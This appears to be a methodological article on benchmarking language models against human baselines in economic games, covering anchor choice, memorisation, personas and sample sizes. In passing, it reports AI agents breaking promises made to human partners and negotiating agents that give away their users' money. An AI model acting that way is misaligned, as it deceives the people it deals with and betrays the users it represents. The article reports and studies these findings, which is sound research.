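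*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result. The researchers had three small models play 121 two-player games, each with a choice between cooperating and defecting, and compared them with over 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona. Without any personas, Llama 3.1 8B reproduced much of the way human cooperation varied from game to game. It cooperated 40% of the time overall, compared with 48% for people. But when the researchers simply asked Llama for its choice, it cooperated almost at random. The human pattern appeared only after they guided its reasoning in steps and had a second model filter out illogical answers.

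When a game has only two options, the cooperation rate gives the full distribution of choices, so a close match on that rate is more informative than a matching average in the dictator game. But it doesn't show that the model reproduces the same mix of players. The original researchers sorted the human players into five groups, including one that mainly wanted to avoid earning less than their opponent (30%) and one that always cooperated (17%). A model could match the cooperation rate in every game even if none of its runs behaved consistently like either group.

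### Do personas from real people widen the distribution correctly?

A persona is a description of the person a model should play. Giving each run a different persona can add variation between simulated people, but that variation has to be the right kind.

Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025), in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, built 1,000 personas from a paid survey of 1,000 Americans. The survey had measured 21 traits, such as altruism, patience and dislike of inequality. Three models then played the ultimatum game with no persona, with six of the traits or with all 21. The human baseline was the MobLab classroom data. The table shows how much the personas reduced the Wasserstein distance from it:

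| Model | Offers, 6 traits | Offers, 21 traits | Responses, 6 traits | Responses, 21 traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 18% | 53% | 69% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14% | 13% | 36% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33% | 23% | 64% | 24% |

Personas made the models considerably more humanlike as responders. Without personas, all three models accepted nearly any offer above 20 coins out of 100. With them, acceptance rose more gradually with the offer, as it does among people.

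The proposers improved less, and the largest improvement is misleading. Gemini offered almost exclusively 40 coins without a persona, and its offers peaked sharply at 50 with one. Its distance from human offers fell by up to a third, mainly because 50 is the most common human offer, but it still offered a narrower range of amounts than people do.

The comparison also favours personas because Kitadai and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes a model give nearly the same answer whenever the prompt is repeated. Almost any set of varied descriptions would have added some spread, so a stricter test would compare the real profiles with invented ones that vary just as much. Even perfect personas might not have matched the baseline, because the survey respondents were American adults of various ages, while the baseline players were students.

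*Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a test by comparing profiles based on real behaviour with general-purpose personas. One model read records of how people had played and scored them from 0 to 10 on features drawn from the research literature. Another model used the resulting profiles to simulate games with different rules, and the researchers compared the results with how new human participants played.

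In public goods games, three-party bargaining and the game in which players request 11 to 20 points, a profile with only the most useful feature brought the simulated outcomes closer to the human ones than general-purpose personas or no profile did. Adding every available feature gave no clear further benefit, and some features on their own made the simulation worse.

Na and colleagues compared the efficiency of groups in public goods games on a scale from 0, where nobody contributes, to 1, where everyone contributes everything. Without rewards or punishments, a group in which everyone gives half scores 0.5, and so does one in which two players give everything and two give nothing. The profiles made the distribution of group results more realistic, but this measure therefore can't show whether they also produced the right mix of conditional cooperators and free riders.

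Profiles taken from one kind of game were also less reliable when used in another. Some helped, but others made the simulation less accurate than having no profile. Someone who wants an AI to reproduce the range of human gifts in the dictator game therefore can't assume that profiles from public goods games will work.

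## How far do these weaknesses move an AI's score?

A benchmark is meant to compare an AI with what a particular group of people would do in the same version of a game. Researchers seldom know that value, so they use a published average instead. The two differ by the sum of several errors:

anchor = value wanted + population error + stakes error + procedure error + publication error + sampling error

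An anchor that is 5 points too low therefore makes every AI look 5 points too generous. The table gives one example size for each error, in percentage points.

| Source of error | Ultimatum offers | Dictator giving |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 8 (Chinese people born by 1950 or later) | 15 (adults in Missouri or first-year students) |
| Stakes | 4 (up to $1 or no money) | 11 (up to $1 or no money) |
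| Procedure | 2 (responders commit in advance or not) | 8 (taking or giving) |
| Selective publication | 1 | 5 |
| Sampling | 2 | 2 |

The Chinese figures come from *Psychological Traces of China's Socio-Economic Reforms in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, in which people divided 100 yuan. Those born in 1950 or earlier offered 53.8% on average, and younger people offered 46%. Oosterbeek and colleagues estimated the 2-point effect of committing in advance.

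The last two rows use *Social preferences across different populations*. Its simple averages are 41.5% for ultimatum offers and 25.3% for dictator giving. Correcting for differences between small and large studies raises them to 42.6% and 30.6%. The 5-point correction for dictator giving may overstate the effect of selective publication, because small studies can differ from large ones for other reasons.

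Errors can also offset one another, which makes them harder to notice. Suppose a benchmark needs the average for paid adults but uses unpaid students. If students give 15 points less than adults and unpaid players give 11 points more than paid ones, the anchor is only 4 points too low. An anchor from paid students would look more suitable but would be 15 points too low. This calculation assumes that pay has the same effect on everyone, which is doubtful because MobLab's unpaid students gave little.

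Copying mistakes can add to the error. Bin Tareaf found that two entries in SILICA's human distribution for the 11-to-20 request game did not match the published table, and corrected them.

### How large an error changes the ranking?

An error of e points in the anchor changes an AI's distance from it by at most e points. The same error can increase one model's distance by e and reduce another's by e, so two models can swap ranks if their distances differ by less than 2e. They swap when the anchor crosses the midpoint between their scores.

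In SILICA's ultimatum game, Qwen2.5-14B offered 40% on average, exactly the anchor, and Llama 3.1 8B came second with 47%. Llama would be closer to people if the anchor were more than 3.5 points too low, because the midpoint between the two offers is 43.5%. *Social preferences across different populations* estimates 42.6%, which would keep Qwen2.5-14B first, but its 95% confidence interval extends to 44.3%, so sampling error alone could put Llama first.

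Differences between populations have a much larger effect. The table shows the twelve models rescored against six human averages. The last column shows the outcome of SILICA's equivalence test when applied to the rounded results that Bin Tareaf reports.

| Human average | Offer | Closest model | Models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | Gemma 2 and Qwen3-8B (22%) | 1 |
| Meta-analysis | 40% | Qwen2.5-14B (40%) | 1 |
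| Chinese people born after 1950 | 46% | Llama 3.1 8B (47%) | 6 |
| Paid workers on Mechanical Turk | 50% | Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen1.5-7B (50%) | 7 |
| Chinese people born by 1950 | 54% | Mistral 7B (51%) | 4 |
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 58% | Qwen2.5-7B (60%) | 1 |

Of the twelve models, Qwen2.5-7B ranks as the least human when the baseline is the Machiguenga average and the most human when it is the Lamalera average. Raising the anchor from 40% to 50% makes the one passing model fail and seven failing models pass.

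A researcher could plausibly choose an anchor of 50%. Kitadai and colleagues, for example, write that people tend to offer close to 50 coins out of 100. That describes the most common offer well, but the average offer in the MobLab data they use is lower, so a researcher who took an anchor from that sentence would be treating the mode as the mean.

The first row also shows that a model can match a group's average offer but respond to offers very differently. Gemma 2 and Qwen3-8B both offered 22%, close to the Machiguenga average. As responders, the Machiguenga rejected only one offer in 21. Qwen3-8B was similar, accepting everything, but Gemma 2 rejected nearly everything.

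### Do the other scores react in the same way?

Similarly, if two human distributions are 5 points apart in Wasserstein distance, an AI's distances from them can differ by at most 5 points.

The typicality test has no such limit, because it depends only on which choice is more common, not by how much. In the earlier example, where 40% of dictators give nothing, 20% give $20 and 40% give $50, Agent B always gives $50 and never loses. But if 41% give nothing and 39% give $50, Agent B loses to everyone who gives nothing, and its loss rate jumps from zero to 41%.

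Brañas-Garza and colleagues found that the share of people who chose a near-equal split was usually 6 to 10 percentage points higher when the money was hypothetical. A typicality score can therefore depend heavily on whether the human players played for real money, especially when two choices are almost equally common.

For treatment effects, what matters is whether the errors differ between the two conditions:

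measured effect = true effect + error in the first condition − error in the second condition

Errors that are the same in both conditions cancel out when the conditions are compared, but some errors differ between them. In the experiment by Amir and colleagues, for instance, payment affected dictator giving much more than ultimatum offers.

### What if the anchor is a range?

Replacing one anchor with another still treats each as exact. It is more realistic to estimate the range in which the average offer in a new human experiment would probably fall.

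The standard deviation of the 75 average offers in the meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues, 5.85 points, includes the sampling error of each experiment, so it also indicates how far the result of another experiment of similar size is likely to be from the mean. If the averages are roughly normally distributed, the 95% range is

40.4 ± 1.99 × 5.85 × √(1 + 1/75) ≈ 29% to 52%

The term 1/75 allows for uncertainty in the mean and makes almost no difference. Eight of SILICA's twelve models fall inside this range. Weighting the experiments by their number of pairs lowers the standard deviation to 4.94 and narrows the range to about 31–50%, which excludes Mistral and leaves seven models inside.

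The result is similar for a larger collection of experiments, compiled by Cochard and colleagues. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* reports that almost 92% of these experiments had average offers between 34% and 57%, and the same eight models fall inside that range. Forty-four of the experiments averaged between 45% and 50%, so the six models that offered 47% to 50% made offers typical of human averages, even though all six failed SILICA's test.

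Whether to use such a range depends on what the benchmark is meant to test. If it is meant to test whether an AI matches the average across all experiments, the relevant uncertainty is only about 1.3 points either way. Including this uncertainty doesn't change SILICA's result, and Qwen2.5-14B is still the only model to pass.

But if the aim is to find out whether the AI's result could have come from one more human experiment, the full spread matters. The 90% interval for the gap would then extend at least 1.645 × 5.85 = 9.6 points in each direction, so no model could pass an equivalence test with a 5-point margin, even one that matched the anchor exactly.

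Many human experiments would also fail SILICA's original test, which requires the whole confidence interval to be within 5 points of the anchor. With a standard deviation of 5.85 points between experiments, about 61% would have an average within 5 points of the anchor. But if an experiment has 32 pairs and individual offers have a standard deviation of about 12.5 points, its confidence interval extends almost 4 points either side of its average. To pass, that average would have to be within about 1.3 points of the anchor, and only one experiment in six would pass. The 12.5 points are a guess, but failing this test is clearly not good evidence that a player isn't human.

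### What do wide ranges cost?

About 95% of human experiments would fall within the range from 29% to 52%, but so do two-thirds of SILICA's models. Some of these models offer exactly half every time, which no human group does. A model that always offered 30% would also fall within the range. An AI could offer 10 percentage points more than people in an identical experiment and still pass.

Dividing the share of human experiments that pass by the share of AI models that pass gives one measure of how informative a pass is. For the wide range, the ratio is 95% / 67%, or about 1.4, so passing is barely more typical of people than of these models. If the only requirement is an average within 5 points of 40.4%, the ratio is 61% / 8%, or about 7. The second ratio is very rough because only one model passed, but it illustrates the trade-off between a narrow range, which wrongly rejects many human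 groups, and a wide one, which accepts models whether or not they behave like people.

The problem is worse for the dictator game, where published averages vary more. *Social preferences across different populations* includes only standard versions of the game played with real money, but the average amount given still ranges from 6% to 47% of the money. A test that accepted anything in that range would reject only models that give almost nothing or about half or more.

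### Is the AI repeating what it has read?

The training text of LLMs probably includes many articles and textbooks about these games. An AI might offer 40% because it weighs fairness against the risk of rejection as people do, or because its training text often included the fact that people offer 40%. Either would produce the same match with the anchor, so we can't tell from the match which explanation is right.

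Bin Tareaf tried to separate them by changing the payoffs. In the altered ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer gets 40 points out of 100 instead of nothing. A responder who wants as many points as possible should therefore reject offers below 40 and accept those above it. One who follows the usual human pattern would start accepting at around 30.

The two responders behave differently only when the offer is between 30 and 40, so Bin Tareaf included 33 and 37 in the fixed schedule of nine offers. Every model faced this schedule in both the standard and the altered game. The table shows what happened to each model's threshold, the highest offer it typically rejected.

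| Threshold in the altered game | Models |
|---|---|
| Where it earns the most points | R1-Distill |
| Higher than in the standard game | Qwen3-14B (from 25 to 33), Qwen2.5-7B (from 33 to 40) |
| Lower than in the standard game | Qwen2.5-14B (from 33 to 10), Mistral 7B (from 50 to 45) |
| Unchanged | Three models |
| Present only in the altered game, at 30 | Qwen3-32B |
| None | Qwen3-8B, Phi-3, Llama 3.1 8B |

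Only R1-Distill, a small model trained to reason before answering, set its threshold where the payoffs required. It rejected offers of 37 or less in over 95% of games and accepted those of 40 or more. Qwen2.5-7B may deserve to be counted too. Its threshold of 40 suggests that it also rejected offers of exactly 40, but this would not lower its payoff because rejecting also yields 40.

Judging the models by the altered game gives very different results from judging them by the anchor. As a proposer, R1-Distill offered only 20%, one of the two offers furthest from the 40% anchor. Qwen2.5-14B matched the anchor exactly, but it became more willing to accept low offers when rejecting them paid more. Its average offer also hardly varied between runs. That would be consistent with the model repeating a well-known number, but it could also just have a habit of proposing a 60–40 split.

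Qwen3-32B shows the clearest sign of recall. It rejected offers of 30 or less but accepted 33 and 37, although it would have earned 7 and 3 more points, respectively, by rejecting them. Its threshold was close to the one researchers usually report for people, not the one that would have earned it the most points.

The same model did something similar in a version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating always earns more points than defecting. It cooperated in each of the first nine rounds, then defected in 32% of final rounds. People often defect at the end of the standard game, when the other player can no longer retaliate, but in this version defecting only loses points.

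### Does failing the altered game prove recall?

Most of the failures are weak evidence of recall. Qwen3-8B accepted 10 points when it could have had 40 by rejecting, and it accepted 10 in the standard game too. A model copying people would have rejected such a low offer in both. The simpler explanation is that Qwen3-8B ignores the payoffs. Bin Tareaf switched off the Qwen3 models' optional reasoning mode, so they might have done better with it on.

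Passing doesn't prove that a model is like people, either. Bin Tareaf had no human participants play the altered game. Some people might reject an offer of 45 out of 100 when they would still get 40 for rejecting it, because they would give up only 5 points to deny the proposer 55. A model that calculates correctly in an unfamiliar game could also still repeat a published result in the familiar one.

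Researchers disagree about how far recall explains the human-like behaviour of LLMs. SILICA was designed partly to address a dispute that began with an experiment by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, in which groups of LLM agents seemed to develop shared conventions. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg argued in 2025 that the agents' behaviour could not be distinguished from repeating human experiments in the training data. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli published a reply.

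Bin Tareaf's own version of the experiment partly supports each side. Agents met in random pairs, and each proposed one of ten names. The aim was for everyone to settle on the same name. With five of the models, the agents agreed in each of the first 20 meetings, always on the first name in the list. Bin Tareaf at first took this as a sign that the models had memorised the result.

But every agent had seen the names in the same order. When each agent received its own random order, the groups still settled on a shared name, but they needed 75 to 129 meetings instead of 50. Fifty was the earliest point at which the experiment could register an agreement. Bin Tareaf concluded that the agents did negotiate, and that the fixed order had hidden this. The models still strongly preferred some names to others, which made agreement easier. The fixed order therefore explains part of what looked like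 recall of the experiment.

Teo argues that LLMs mainly retrieve something else, the textbook solution. Teo writes human behaviour as

human choice = game-theory solution + δ

where δ is the systematic departure that comes from people's limited ability to calculate. An LLM that has seen the solution in its training text can produce it without those limits, so Teo predicts that δ will be close to zero for LLMs in well-known games. If someone prompts a model to act fairly or fear losses, Teo would count the result as retrieval too, because the training text also describes people who behave that way.

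Results from the ultimatum game fit the prediction poorly. The textbook solution is the smallest positive offer, yet none of SILICA's models offered less than 20% on average. Teo's own table of earlier studies also includes models that gave more than people in the dictator game, where the solution is to give nothing. Models may sometimes retrieve the solution, but they can also reproduce the human average, the common human choice of half or a general norm of fairness. Training on published results could make an AI look more or less human, depending on which of these dominates.

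### Which conclusions survive rescoring?

A conclusion is more trustworthy if it holds for many plausible anchors. The table shows how far the human average could move before each of four conclusions from SILICA would change, assuming SILICA's margins stay fixed.

| Conclusion | Human averages for which it holds |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B makes the most human ultimatum offers | 31% to 43.5% |
| Most models match people's first-round contributions to a public good | about 47% to 60% |
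| No model matches people's tenth-round contributions | about 10% to 39% |
| No model cooperates as often as people in the prisoner's dilemma | 8% to 72% |

The second conclusion is fragile because it depends on using the usual baseline of 50%. The 21 laboratories that ran the same one-round game averaged 61%, and with that baseline only about four of the eleven models would pass instead of eight.

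The third is much safer. Human contributions in the tenth round are 15% in SILICA's anchor, about 27% using Burton-Chellew and West's rate of decline, and 37% in the experiment by Isaac, Walker and Thomas. No model passes with any of these figures.

In the prisoner's dilemma, every model cooperated in either at least 73% of rounds or at most 7%. SILICA's human range is 20% to 50%, so its limits would have to be badly wrong for any model to fall inside the true range.

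Very large gaps between AI and human offers in the ultimatum game also remain despite these weaknesses. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, GPT-5 mini offered 8% on average and Llama 3.2 3B offered 68%. All 75 results in the meta-analysis fall between 26% and 58%, so choosing a different published average would not make either model look typical.

Failures of direction can be even more robust, because they don't depend on an exact level. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, tested five small open models over 100 rounds, with either the same partner throughout or changing partners. They compared the models with people from an earlier experiment. People cooperated about half as often when their partners changed:

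| Player | Same partner | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Phi Mini | 28% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |

Llama 3.1 8B also cooperated more with changing partners than with the same one. The comparison isn't perfect, because the models' opponents in the second condition had no memory of earlier rounds, unlike the human players. But the table shows that a single cooperation rate can be misleading. Phi's 28% with the same partner is almost identical to the human rate with changing partners, although Phi, unlike humans, cooperated more when partners changed.

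The direction of an effect is not a safe test for every treatment. In SILICA, the option to punish other players lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison, by up to 53 percentage points. The models that spent the most on punishment generally had the largest falls. The human baseline is one experiment in which punishment raised contributions, but that increase often disappeared among the students in sixteen cities. A model whose contributions stay the same may therefore resemble some human groups, while a fall of 53 points would be hard to reconcile with either human result.

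## What would a better human baseline need?

The right human data depend on what the comparison is for. A company might use an AI to predict how people will behave towards one another. It might instead want to know how people will treat an AI that bargains with them, or to judge whether the AI behaves well.

Predicting how people treat one another requires data from people playing with people, and nearly all the published averages are of this kind. They are a poor guide to how people will treat an AI. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment with 3,552 participants, who were less fair, trusting and cooperative when they dealt with an LLM. They also demanded more in the ultimatum game when an LLM made the offer, so an AI that made the same offers as people do might have more of them rejected.

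*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) reports an experiment in which people played a guessing game for real money. The winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average guess, and the game-theory solution is for everyone to guess zero. The same people guessed lower against LLMs than against other people, mainly because more of them chose zero. Participants explained this by the LLMs' reasoning ability and, unexpectedly, willingness to cooperate.

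How people respond also depends on how the AI behaves. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* describes an experiment in which 1,152 people could exchange messages with their partner before deciding whether to cooperate. The researchers gave AI agents a selfish, a cooperative or a fair persona, and only the fair agents drew as much cooperation as human partners did. Like the human participants, the fair agents sometimes broke promises they had made before the game, which few users would want an AI to do on their behalf.

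### What do people consider appropriate?

Typical behaviour may be the wrong standard for judging whether an AI behaves well. The 28% anchor describes how much dictators give, which may differ from how much people think dictators should give.

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked what is appropriate when an LLM makes a decision for someone. A representative sample of 1,153 people in Britain rated all 11 ways of dividing £10 in whole pounds, using a four-point scale from very inappropriate (−1) to very appropriate (+1). Half read that a person, the dictator, chose the division, and half read that this person had delegated the choice to an LLM. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer, so the ratings measure what people believe others find appropriate.

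The equal split got the highest average rating whether a person or an LLM was the dictator. By this standard, an AI should give half, even though that is 22 percentage points more than the average person gives.

People still judged the LLM more harshly, rating it lower for every gift from £0 to £7, with no clear difference for larger gifts. Even the equal split was rated 0.20 lower, almost a third of the distance between neighbouring answers, so some people probably objected to the delegation itself. On average, the drop was larger for selfish splits than for generous ones. Nearly twice as many people gave their highest rating to giving away the whole £10 when the dictator was an LLM.

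In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it is to reject each possible offer in the ultimatum game. They rated rejections by an LLM about the same as rejections by a person. They rated rejection as more appropriate when an LLM made the offer, but the difference was clear only for offers above half the money. These ratings give no reason to think an AI should accept low offers that its user would have refused.

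Researchers disagree about how to interpret AI players that give more than people do. Einwiller and colleagues describe this as altruism and suggest it could come from training, a lack of self-interest, or treating fairness as the safe answer. But altruism usually means giving up something of one's own, and an AI acting for a user gives away the user's money.

*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents that bargain for a user, and takes its standard from American agency law. An agent must be loyal to the person it represents, stay within its authority, keep that person's confidences, and be candid and diligent. An agent that closes every deal can violate all these duties. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) likewise counts it as a failure when an agent is too accommodating or prefers agreement even on terms that are bad for the user.

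The right reading depends on what the user wants. Someone who asks an AI to divide a restaurant bill fairly probably wants an equal split, while someone who asks it to sell a bicycle does not want it to give the buyer half the proceeds. The British ratings can't show what users want in such cases, because the raters were onlookers with no share in the £10. A better baseline would come from asking people how they want an AI to divide their own money, and paying them according to those instructions.

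### Nine requirements

Whatever the purpose, the weaknesses of the published averages suggest the following requirements:

| Requirement | Main reason | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A named population and a sample from it | Averages differ between groups | Recruiting beyond students and online workers |
| The same instructions for people and AI, at the same time | Small changes in procedure alter choices | A new human experiment |
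| Stated incentives | People give less when the money is real | The stakes themselves |
| Individual-level data | Averages hide different types of player | Consent and anonymisation |
| Several anchors | A single anchor can decide the ranking | More data and no single headline score |
| Sources and versions for every anchor | Copying errors and corrections change scores | Careful records |
| Margins fixed in advance | Researchers could otherwise pick a convenient one | A poor choice is hard to undo |
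| New games or altered payoffs | A model may repeat published results | No existing human data |
| A human-against-human distance | People don't match one another exactly either | A second human sample |

### Who should play, and under what conditions?

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google DeepMind researchers Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a standard sample for measuring AI's cognitive abilities, made up of demographically representative adults with at least an upper secondary education. These adults would do the same tasks as the AI, with the same instructions, response format and tools. Each AI would then get a place on the human distribution, such as the 80th percentile.

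Most of this would suit economic games too, but the education requirement would not. Burnell and colleagues include it because schooling develops many of the abilities they want to measure. In a study of fairness, it would exclude many people whose norms matter as much as anyone's. Percentiles also need a different interpretation than on a reasoning test, where higher is better. Someone who gives away everything in a dictator game is near the top of the distribution, but their behaviour is not especially human-like or necessarily admirable.

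*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) aims to compare AI with the world's population. No test has a sample like that, so the paper uses an LLM to estimate how many people worldwide would answer a question correctly, given the success rate of a known group. As a check, the LLM also predicted a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, and the errors were low for the best prompts.

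This is an inexpensive way to correct for a narrow sample, but that check used test questions with right answers. Estimating worldwide generosity in the same way would mean judging LLMs against an LLM's estimate of how people behave. LLMs have trouble reproducing differences between populations, so the estimate could contain the same error that the benchmark should detect.

The best evidence for testing people and AI with identical procedures comes from outside economics. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested people and 20 AI models on the same questions about images. People answered 67% correctly when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, and 81% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Thirteen models beat the lower human score, but only six beat the higher one.

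Researchers who rely on published experiments often can't reproduce the procedure exactly. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns a published experiment into a program for AI participants. Twelve social scientists each used it to rebuild a study they knew well. Together they had to review 98 details the tool had flagged as missing, unclear or contradictory, about eight per study. Many may have been trivial, but wording and procedure can change choices in these games a great deal. In principle, such a program could also present the game to people, which would ensure that they and the AI read the same text.

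A description of the incentives should cover the size of the stakes, the share of participants who were paid and what participants believed about payment. Researchers can afford ordinary stakes, since a dictator game with 100 dictators and $10 each costs $1,000 however they divide the money. They can afford stakes that are very large relative to income only where incomes are low, as in the Indian villages. A researcher who wants to know how Americans would divide a year's income therefore has to use smaller stakes or study a poorer population.

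### What should researchers publish?

Individual choices are more useful than averages because other researchers can calculate any score from them, including ones nobody had thought of when the data were collected. They can also reweight the sample by age or exclude people who misunderstood the rules. HumanStudy-Bench compares AI with published summaries instead of individual records. This makes many more experiments usable, but the benchmark can't show whether an AI reproduces the mix of people behind an effect.

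HumanStudy-Bench does meet part of the requirement for several anchors. Liu and colleagues chose its 12 studies from about 100 candidates and score only hypotheses that later independent research supports. For some hypotheses, the later research tested the same or a closely matched comparison. For others, it supports only the broader effect. They illustrate the evidence with three effects, measured on roughly comparable scales:

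| Effect | Original size | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum offers exceed dictator offers | 1.58 | 0.39, 0.40, 1.12 |
| People take more risks when a choice is about losses than about gains | 1.05 | 0.31, 0.52, 0.97 |
| Students think their peers are more comfortable with campus drinking than they are themselves | 1.31 | 0.44, 0.70, 1.04 |

All nine later estimates are smaller than the original, and on average about half as large. It would take almost no extra work to score each AI against both these estimates and the original sizes that the benchmark uses.

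Anchors also need sources and version numbers so that readers can trace mistakes, such as the two wrong entries in SILICA's human distribution. The AI needs a version number too. Liu and colleagues had to use Grok 4.3 for part of one test because Grok 4.1 Fast was no longer available.

Reporting is often much worse than this. Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 position paper in which Wei and colleagues found that human baselines for AI often rest on small convenience samples, use different questions for people and models, and give no measure of uncertainty. Kang and colleagues audited 101 reports that introduce image-question benchmarks. They found that 52 had no human score, and another 28 gave one without stating how many people took part.

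*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) contains a checklist that would fix most of these omissions. The checklist is for tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but little in its section on human baselines is specific to weapons. A report should describe who the participants were, how researchers recruited them, how they performed and how their test differed from the AI's. It should also name the exact model version, state which results would prove its conclusions wrong, and state whether the researchers registered these conditions in advance. A version for economic games would need to add the stakes and each participant's role or roles.

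A checklist improves the reporting of a baseline but not the baseline itself. A report could satisfy every item and still be based on an unsuitable sample of 20 students.

### How many people are enough?

The number of people a baseline needs depends on how far the AI's average may be from the human average. Suppose choices have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and the two averages must be within 5 points of each other. The AI can be run thousands of times, so its average can be treated as fixed and only the human average is uncertain.

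The AI passes an equivalence test only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap fits inside the margin. The estimated gap must therefore be smaller than ε − 1.645 × s, where ε is the margin and s is the standard error.

If the true gap is zero, the estimate will be within 1.645 standard errors of zero 90% of the time. For the test to have 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of passing such an AI, ε − 1.645 × s must therefore equal 1.645 × s. This gives ε = 3.29 × s. Since s is the standard deviation σ divided by the square root of the number of people n,

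n = (3.29 × σ / ε)² = (3.29 × 0.20 / 0.05)² ≈ 173

Changing the assumptions can raise this number considerably:

| Situation | People needed |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation 20 points, margin 5 points, true gap zero | 173 |
| Standard deviation 25 points, as in dictator games with a human recipient | 271 |
| True gap of 2 points | about 380 |
| Margin of 3 points | 481 |

With only 32 people and a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval would extend 5.8 points on either side. Even an AI whose average exactly matched the sample's would then fail a test with a 5-point margin.

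Comparing two equally large and varied samples takes twice as many people in each, or 346 in the basic case. AI choices usually vary less than human ones, so the two groups rarely have the same standard deviation. *Equivalence Tests*, a primer on the method, gives a version based on Welch's t-test that doesn't assume equal standard deviations.

The sample of 173 people covers one population and one version of a game. Comparing an AI with six populations would take 1,038 people, or more if each dictator needs a separate recipient. This is modest by the standards of recent online experiments.

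A precise average from one laboratory may still differ from the average elsewhere. When 21 laboratories ran the public goods game with the same script, the between-study spread (τ) was about 8.5 points. Estimating the average across all such laboratories with a standard error of 5 / 3.29 ≈ 1.5 points would take more than 30 laboratories, however many people each one tested. For most purposes, choosing a few relevant populations and reporting the AI's distance from each would be more sensible.

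### When does a match mean something?

It is best to set a margin according to the consequences of a mistake. If a charity uses an AI to predict donations and can tolerate an error of 5%, the margin is 5%. When there is no such practical limit, researchers can base the margin on how much people differ from one another. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) does this for tasks in which people label data, such as deciding whether a comment is offensive. The margin then reflects differences that researchers already tolerate between people, but it may be wide if people disagree a lot.

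An AI can be inside a sensible margin without having reacted to the experiment at all. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, compare AI with a dummy that always predicts a treatment effect of zero. If b is the human effect and s is its standard error, the dummy passes the equivalence test whenever

|b| + 1.645 × s < ε

Researchers can calculate this before they run any AI. For example, Larney and colleagues estimated that larger stakes change ultimatum offers by 0.02 standard deviations, with a standard error of about 0.06. The left side of the formula is then about 0.12, so an AI whose offers didn't change with the stakes would pass a test with a margin of 0.20. The difference between ultimatum and dictator offers is a better test because it is usually large, so an AI that made the same offer in both games would fail.

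Shao and colleagues applied the check to GPT-4's predictions for 156 treatment effects in American survey experiments. With a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, GPT-4 passed on 58 effects and the dummy on 72. The dummy also passed on 42 of GPT-4's 58. The other 16 are better evidence that GPT-4 responded to the treatments, because a model whose predictions didn't depend on the treatments would be expected to get only one or two such passes by chance. Looking only at the number of passes would have missed this evidence and ranked GPT-4 below a dummy that uses no information about people.

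Tests that compare only average levels have the same problem. A program that always gives away 28% of the money in a dictator game would pass them, so a benchmark should report how simple programs like this score.

At the other extreme, a perfect match is too much to expect. Suppose again that 40% of dictators give nothing, 20% give $20 and 40% give $50. Two random groups of 173 people from this population would typically have a Wasserstein distance of about $2 by chance alone. For groups of 30, it would be about $5. An AI within this distance of the human sample is as close to it as another group of people would typically be.

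The distance between human groups is larger when it includes differences between laboratories. Average contributions in the 21 laboratories had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, so two laboratories chosen at random would differ by about 10 points on average. An AI that differed from one laboratory by 8 points would be closer to it than the typical human group is.

For an AI that imitates particular individuals, the baseline is how well those people reproduce their own answers. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes two such projects. In one, AI agents predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people repeated them two weeks later. In the other, which included behavioural economics experiments, the figure was 88%.

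An AI that is more consistent than people also fails to match them. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) asks people and nine LLMs the same questions more than once, counts excessive consistency as an error, and finds that models often answer too consistently. The researchers work for a company that simulates survey respondents and could use a universal pass mark to sell its product, but they don't set one. They recommend choosing tests to suit the intended use and fixing tolerances beforehand. *AltRA-Test* (2026) applies a similar rule to AI that labels data, which fails if it raises or lowers agreement among the labellers by more than the allowed margin.

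### Games the AI hasn't read about

A model that knows the published results may match people in the standard games but not in others. According to Hullman and colleagues, a review of 53 studies comparing LLMs with people found only one that used new scenarios.

Asking a model whether it recognises an experiment isn't enough to establish whether the published results influenced its answers. In Shao and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised a published experiment on climate norms in all 20 attempts but did not reproduce the published figure for the norm. A model can recognise a study without remembering its results, and it could presumably also be influenced by results it doesn't recognise.

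Hullman and colleagues describe a way to estimate an AI's accuracy even if it has memorised some of the games. The researcher first lists every game of interest. For example, four endowments, three group sizes and five rates of return give 60 public goods games. People and the AI then play 15 of them, chosen at random. Because the choice was random, the AI's average error in these 15 games is an unbiased estimate of its average error in all 60, but not in games outside the list.

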